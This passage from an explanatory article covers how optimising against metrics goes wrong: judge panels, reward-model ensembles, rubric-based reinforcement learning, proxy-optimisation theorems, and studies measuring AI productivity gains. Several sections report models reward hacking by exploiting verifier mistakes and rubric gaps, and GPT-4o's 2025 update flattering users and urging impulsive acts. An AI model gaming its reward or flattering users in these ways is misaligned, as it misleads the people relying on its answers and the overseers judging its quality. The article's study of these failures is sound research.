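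Afrin and Shihab use this reasoning to prove that, on average, the panel overrates the winner by at most

b + √(2v ln K)

where b is the panel's average error on that prompt, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect which one wins. Leaving b out, the limits in units of one judge's standard deviation are:

| Panel | 20 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.4 | 3.7 |
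| Ten judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Ten independent judges | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 1,024 raises the limit by only about 41%. But the limit is higher for ten correlated judges with 1,024 candidates than for one judge with 20, so a developer who adds judges and also searches more candidates may end up no safer.

The winner can also be worse than another candidate in the pool. A worse candidate wins only if the judges' errors favour it by at least the difference in quality, so the average loss in quality is at most 2√(2v ln K). In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit and the loss never exceeded 12% of its limit, so the formulas describe a worst case. They apply only to choosing from a pool of candidates, not to training in which a model keeps changing in response to its judges, as Shy-hunyuan-MT's did.

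### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models met the same problem when they began training models on reward models' scores. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking. An obvious remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Using simulated preferences, Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles worked well.

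Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the idea on preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time.

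Reward models built on the same starting model were more alike, and each overrated the outputs that the others ranked highest. Ensembles with different starting models therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in later training, and both worked better than a single reward model. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because all the reward models in an ensemble had similar weaknesses. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers.

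A recent study by Afrin and Shihab found similar results. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used five reward models to choose one answer per problem. Averaging the five scores reduced overstatement compared with a single reward model and slightly improved the choice of answers. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did clearly better than the plain average. For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct, but the reward models together chose a correct answer for only 10%.

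## Training a model on a list of criteria

Developers can write down what a good answer should contain and train a language model on that list instead of relying on reward models. The list is called a rubric, and the method is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. Developers use it for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right. One question may come with 20 or 30 criteria, so the method brings the use of many metrics into training.

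Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A verifier, which is another language model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. The training program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total weight. If a criterion describes something undesirable, the answer earns its weight by avoiding it. The result is a reward between 0 and 1.
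4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby's fever gives 4 points for explaining when to seek urgent care and 2 points each for advice on fluids, clothing and taking a temperature. An answer that covers urgent care and temperature gets 6 out of 10. An answer that covers fluids, clothing and temperature but not urgent care also gets 6.

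A model can earn a high reward without giving good answers if the verifier makes mistakes or if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately.

### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. In some runs a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, graded the model's answers against rubrics, and in others a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B, did. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of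 science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. An agreement rate of 83% on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how a verifier will perform once a model is training against it.

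Training with the weak verifier helped at first. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200. It then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain, while the scores the weak verifier gave kept rising. With the strong verifier, the model reached 0.316 by step 450.

The researchers also had a language model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied, or that lacked a required explanation. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A panel of such verifiers might therefore share many errors, as the translation metrics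 did.

Some of the strong verifier's apparent mistakes may be errors by the panel, which is a useful check but can be wrong. On a separate set of answers that human experts had marked, the verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by giving a verifier a known fault, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the fault, and the reward without the bonus levelled off or fell. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. The model trained without the bonus scored 47.4.

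Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to notice when training has stopped helping without using the panel's scores. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric. As training improves the model, the difference shrinks, because the model increasingly writes such answers without being shown the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores, whereas the weak verifier's scores gave no reason to stop.

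### When the rubric leaves something out

A better verifier can't fix a faulty rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained medical model with the one they had trained using the strong verifier. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

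| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should include, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or other undesirable content. This imbalance is understandable, because a doctor can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way it could be misleading, long-winded or wrong.

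During training, the model met more of the criteria for including content (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the other criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers became nearly three times as long. Meeting more of the criteria for including content was associated with more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The longer answers contained more errors largely because they contained more claims.

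The reversal from 85.8% to 78.4% is probably larger than neutral observers would find. When judging without a rubric, the judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they are particularly unfavourable to the kind of answer the training had produced. A patient who wanted every possibility covered might have preferred the trained model.

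The evidence that imbalanced rubrics caused the decline is also only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues found that overall quality fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points, and noted that HealthBench's criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on things to include. But they tested the same trained model on both sets of questions. To show that balanced rubrics do less harm, they would have to train a model on them.

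Overall quality still fell much less with the strong verifier. By one judge's ratings, it fell by 0.95 points in medicine, compared with 2.26 with the weak verifier, and by 0.31 points in science, compared with 1.65. A developer with a poor verifier should probably replace it before rewriting the rubrics.

### Why omitted features suffer

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical counterpart to Manheim's worry about a school that neglects art because its score covers only reading and arithmetic. The paper describes a world with several features that people value. More of each is better, each has a lowest possible value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one feature requires reducing another. An AI system maximises a proxy that includes only some of the features.

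They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, that state has every feature missing from the proxy at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of the missing features were still above its minimum. The system could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the system could not have finished optimising. The proof works for any number of metrics, as long as the proxy leaves out at least one feature.

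Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of an outcome is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. If none of the four can fall below zero, maximising the sum of revenue and engagement sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1, whereas setting all four to 5 would give 20.

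This result doesn't show that optimisation leaves people worse off than when they started, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, the final outcome can be arbitrarily bad if some missing feature can fall low enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but raises two objections to the second. One is that missing features may not be able to fall low enough. Suppose people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

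2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

A system that maximises only happiness ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a total of 4.25. The best possible total is 6.64, with both at 3.32. If both start at 3, optimising happiness lowers the total from 6 to 4.25. But if both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because happiness gains 2.25 and beauty loses only 2.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. One could rescale the total in this example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of outcomes. Maximising happiness would still lead to the same poor outcome, but the condition would no longer hold.

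Neth replaces it with two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible outcome, at least one missing feature is above its minimum. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some missing feature is above its minimum today and every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are today.

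This repair makes the argument clearer, but the argument now depends heavily on the Actual Balance assumption. Given the first theorem, Actual Balance nearly amounts to assuming that full optimisation will be harmful, so people have to judge case by case whether it is true. It is plausible for medical advice, because an answer with the lowest possible accuracy, no matter how complete, would be worse than an ordinary one.

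### What a second metric adds

Neth remarks that a set of proxies can still miss features that matter. Extending the example to three equally valued features shows how much a second metric can help all the same. Let none of them fall below 0, and let

2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20

The system maximises the sum of whichever features the proxy includes:

| Features in the proxy | x | y | z | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
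| x | 4.17 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 |
| x and y | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 6.50 |
| x, y and z | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 8.21 |

Adding y to the proxy raises the total from 4.17 to 6.50, more than halfway to the best possible result, but z still falls to zero.

Whether two metrics are enough to avoid harm depends on the starting point. If all three features start at 2, for a total of 6, optimising x alone makes things worse, but optimising x and y together makes them better. If all three start at 2.5, for a total of 7.5, both approaches make things worse.

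The amount of optimisation also matters. Suppose x, y and z all start at 2 and the system uses up spare resources before it takes any from z. At first x and y can both rise to 3 while z stays at 2, which raises the total value from 6 to 8, nearly the best possible. After that, x and y can grow only if z shrinks. Reducing z to 0 lets x and y grow by only about 0.25 each, so the total falls to 6.50. The proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 6 to 6.50, so someone watching only the two metrics would see no reason to stop.

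Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the features missing from the proxy constant, or regularly changing which features the proxy includes. Neth objects that both approaches require people to measure features they left out because they couldn't measure them. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. People can do this without measuring every feature, but they need to notice the decline, which may be delayed or have other causes.

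### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. If a rubric always includes "well-organized", a model can earn that credit on every question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. With criteria missing at random, this trick earns a reward less reliably. At each step, the training program scores all answers to a question against the same shortened list, so the comparison between them stays fair.

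They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the results on separate tests. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
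| About 30% dropout | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The largest gain in medicine, 3 points, was for the 4-billion-parameter model. Scores still declined after their peak. In science, the largest model's score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout.

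In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, probably because the shortened lists no longer covered everything that mattered. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did even worse, scoring 27.0 late in training.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If two criteria state the same requirement and each is independently dropped 50% of the time, both are missing only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes the whole requirement 50% of the time. This further improved the late scores in both subjects at every model size.

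Stopping earlier would have worked about as well as dropout. In medicine, the ordinary model's peak of 31.2 was higher than the late score of either dropout run in the table. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the verifier. Dropout is useful mainly because it reduces the drop in score from training for too long.

Leaving out criteria at random can't help with features that the rubric never included. Each criterion is equally likely to be left out, so on average the reward still favours the same things. The stronger judge also marked answers against lists of criteria, so the experiment could not detect a decline in anything those lists omitted.

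### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a different explanation for the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. It attributes much of the reversal to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. The second answer about the baby's fever left out urgent care but made up the points in this way.

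The paper scores medical answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Ordinary rubric training raised the coverage of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

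The researchers also tested the reward directly by editing 300 of the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go next. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, suppose urgent care and temperature form one group worth 6 points, and fluids and clothing form another worth 4. The answer that covers urgent care and temperature still gets 6, but the one that leaves out urgent care drops from 6 to 4. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that includes a condition for failing it, such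 as delaying urgent care.

The paper compares this with several other changes:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, important criteria count more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
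| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the criteria were combined helped, even when their wording stayed the same, while shortening the answers or changing the weights barely helped. This is good evidence that summing the criteria caused part of the damage. But ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points that ordinary training had lost, so the model still scored lower on appropriateness than before training.

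The paper attributes the remaining loss to ProRubric still adding up the groups, which lets a model gain by writing more. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version with a single group, and so nothing to add up, reached only 36.9. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics leave out important faults, may account for some of the rest.

Lighter use of the same kind of rubric worked better. When the researchers trained the model to imitate published answers to medical and other questions, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric, its appropriateness score rose to 66.3 and its coverage also improved. This isn't a clean comparison, because the answers came from an existing dataset rather than the model's own attempts. The model also got worse on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge. Still, picking the best of six answers optimizes for the rubric score far less than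 hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do.

The harm also did not occur in every domain. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the ordinary weighted sum, and two judges who saw no rubric overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. Across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 39.2 to 45.6 with ordinary rubric training and to 46.9 with ProRubric. A developer who looked only at that average would have good reason to use either method and might not notice the problem with medical advice.

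### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT has had a similar problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

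OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

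Adding a useful signal to a training reward could make the reward favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.69. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. Adding a metric to a training reward reduces the influence of the others, even though adding it to a report would leave them unchanged.

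Before the launch, OpenAI also ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Neither specifically measured sycophancy. The users' approval was also weak confirmation, because OpenAI had trained the model on similar feedback and people may approve of being flattered.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The update's metrics were favourable, and the company chose to launch it despite these few subjective impressions. It later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had noticed something its other tests missed.

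This is the company's own account, and the company calls its diagnosis of the training problem an early assessment. It gives no weights for the signals and no results from training without the thumbs-up data, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. The account of the launch decision is more convincing because the company is admitting something against its own interest.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, which should help catch the fault if it returns. It also promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good. That gives testers a way to stop a model with a fault nobody can measure yet, but someone will still have to decide when vague unease justifies delaying a release.

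## Measuring how much AI speeds up programming and AI research

People can be badly wrong about how AI affects their own work, even though OpenAI's testers were right to suspect that something was wrong with GPT-4o. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a study in which experienced programmers worked with and without AI. AI slowed them down, but afterwards they believed it had made them faster.

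*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

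| | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The last two figures both come from the developers, who logged their own hours. But logging the hours spent on a task is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken the other way, so the measured figure is more reliable. Its confidence interval is still wide, from 2% to 39% slower. The figure also comes from experts working on code they knew very well, with tools that are now old, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues stress that AI may be useful in many other settings.

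Earlier studies had found gains, but most had measured output rather than time. In two experiments with set tasks, programmers using AI finished 56% faster in one and 21% faster in the other. Field studies found that output rose by 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). Becker and colleagues object that AI can write longer code that does the same thing, and that developers can split one job into several pull requests. A company that counted pull requests could therefore see a gain even if every job took longer. METR avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

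### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so a small slowdown is still possible in either group.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

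Suppose a developer has one task like that, plus eight one-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time. If she submits only the short tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Across all nine tasks, AI would cut her time from 28 hours to 9.2, a saving of 67%. Recruiting more developers who chose tasks this way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

Even the hours had become hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR therefore began looking for other study designs, and *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one. All participants had eight hours to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They could all use AI, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match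 what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This design removes the reason for refusing to take part, but it compares one model with another, not with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people take 19% longer, as the early-2025 tools did, people with Fable 5 would be about 1.5 times as fast as people without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. The pilot is also somewhat less realistic because it uses a single task with an easily measured result. Becker and colleagues had criticised earlier experiments for using artificial tasks.

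*we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests another way to get a baseline, using old records of how long tasks took people before they had AI. Results could then be expressed in hours of work by an unassisted engineer in 2022. But this works only for tasks missing from the models' training data, since a model might otherwise reproduce a solution it was trained on.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

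People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks quicker. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes the speed-up on tasks a person would do in a typical day without AI (old tasks) from the speed-up on tasks they do once they have it (new tasks). A third measure is the increase in the value of their work.

Suppose a researcher used to spend seven hours a day on experiments and one hour making a chart. AI lets her make charts ten times as fast but doesn't help with experiments. Her old day's work now takes 7.1 hours, so she is 1.13 times as fast on old tasks. But charts now take so little time that she spends six hours on experiments and two hours making 20 charts. This new day's work would have taken 26 hours without AI, so she is 3.25 times as fast on new tasks.

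The increase in value should be somewhere between these figures. She could have made more charts by hand before but chose not to, so the extra charts are probably worth less than the hours they would have taken. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models this and discusses "Cadillac tasks", for which the speed-up on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value. Two colleagues could therefore correctly report 1.13 and 3.25 for the same researcher.

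The value of work is hard to observe, so researchers often ask people to estimate it. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. When the question was worded one way, respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026 (METR, 2026). The first trial was under way in March 2025, and developers in it felt faster with AI but were slower. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial. The survey is good evidence that technical workers find AI increasingly useful, but weaker evidence of how large the gain is.

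Records of people using AI avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. At METR, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, to find an upper limit on the gains. Transcripts can probably provide only an upper limit, because someone reading them can estimate how long the agent's work would have taken by hand, but not whether anybody would have bothered to do it.

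### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks usually run automated tests on an agent's code and count it as correct if it passes. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and is adequately documented.

The newest evidence is about office work more generally. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

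*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, March 2026) reports how four maintainers from three projects judged 296 changes that AI agents had written for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR needed to adjust because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human contributor would.

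A smaller METR study from August 2025 used 18 tasks from projects in the first trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge.

Newer agents may do better with maintainers. The pass rate is still useful for measuring whether an agent can write code that works, but it omits the time somebody spends cleaning the code up. This omission helps explain how models could do so well on benchmarks in early 2025 while slowing experienced developers down. More automated tests would catch more bugs, but they would not show whether a maintainer could understand the code.

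### What the AI companies measured

The same questions arise, with more at stake, when AI companies use AI to develop better AI. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes two views. Some observers think fully automated AI research is coming and could lead to rapid progress that people struggle to understand and control. Others see AI as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use.

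OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

Google DeepMind was more cautious. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress and that its internal capability index was rising at a steady rate. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Anthropic reported that its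 contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but in April it had said that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

These metrics support different claims:

| Metric | What it counts | What it omits | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | Time that agents run | Whether their work is useful | Researchers rely heavily on agents |
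| Tasks completed unaided | Delegated tasks that succeed | Tasks nobody delegates, and time spent checking | Agents can do more of the work they receive |
| AI's share of code | Code that AI wrote | Time people spend guiding and reviewing it | People write less code by hand |
| Changes that need people | Changes with human guidance or contributions | How much help each one needs | AI does not yet develop software alone |
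| Amount of code merged | Lines of code | Whether the code is longer than necessary, or worth having | Contributors produce more code |
| Capability index over time | How good new models are | What progress would have been without AI | Overall progress has or hasn't accelerated |

OpenAI's success rate is closer to what people want to know than the amount of code, but it depends on which tasks researchers delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed on 75% of those that involved writing complex code for serving models to users. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring made up 80% of the tasks, it would be 68%, even though the agents were no better at either. OpenAI's September figures show notable growth in the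 use of agents for monitoring between January and August, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% may have come from a change in the mix of tasks. The success rate could also understate progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved.

The time saved also depends on how long people spend checking results and redoing failures, so a 46% success rate doesn't mean that research takes 46% less time. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 tasks that would each take three hours, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the 54 failures from scratch. The total falls from 300 hours to 212, so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. If each check took an hour and a half, delegating would take slightly longer than doing everything by hand. Longer tasks need more attention while they run, and OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful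 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's method for identifying successes also raises questions. For the September figures, it used an AI agent to classify outcomes and excluded the uncertain ones. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, the exclusion will make the success rate look too high.

In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in improving its successors a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. His claim and the October finding could both be true, despite the apparent conflict. If improvements were getting harder to find, AI might have prevented a slowdown and kept the capability index rising at its old rate. The finding is stronger evidence that progress did not accelerate dramatically than that AI contributed nothing.

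Google's figures also show that AI's share of the code is a poor proxy for the speed of research. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but the company saw no significant acceleration. Its release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks that autumn is also weak evidence of faster research, since a company can release models more often without improving them any faster.

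Outside investigators have had trouble measuring the speedup too. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions. METR later got much more access to internal information, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

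### The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up

A large speed-up on some tasks can speed up a whole project much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent writing code. If AI makes coding five times faster, the coding takes 10 days instead of 50. The other work still takes 50 days, so the whole project takes 60 days, which is about 1.67 times faster.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computers inspired. If a share f of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

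1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.17 | 10.3 | 20 |

If AI helps with only half of a project, making that half 20 times faster rather than five times faster saves a little more time. Making 80% of the project five times faster saves much more. So OpenAI's figures for different kinds of task are more informative than its overall success rate, because they show where people still have to do the work. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced.

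The law also helps us interpret Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Suppose each research result needs a fixed amount of code, and researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on work that AI doesn't speed up. Even instant coding could then only double the number of results, and so the amount of code. An eightfold increase would have to come from longer code for the same purpose, code that people previously wouldn't have bothered to write, or help with the other work too.

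But researchers don't have to keep the same mix of work. If code takes little time to write, they can run ten rough experiments instead of carefully planning one, and the gain could exceed the limit in the table. Computing power may then become the bottleneck, since each experiment needs some. OpenAI acknowledges this and notes that its researchers ran more experiments in 2026 partly because they had more computing power.

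Scientists outside the AI companies also tend to expect large benefits. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it helps people finish research tasks faster. But Liao and colleagues warn that gains on some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

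### Evidence that could change people's minds

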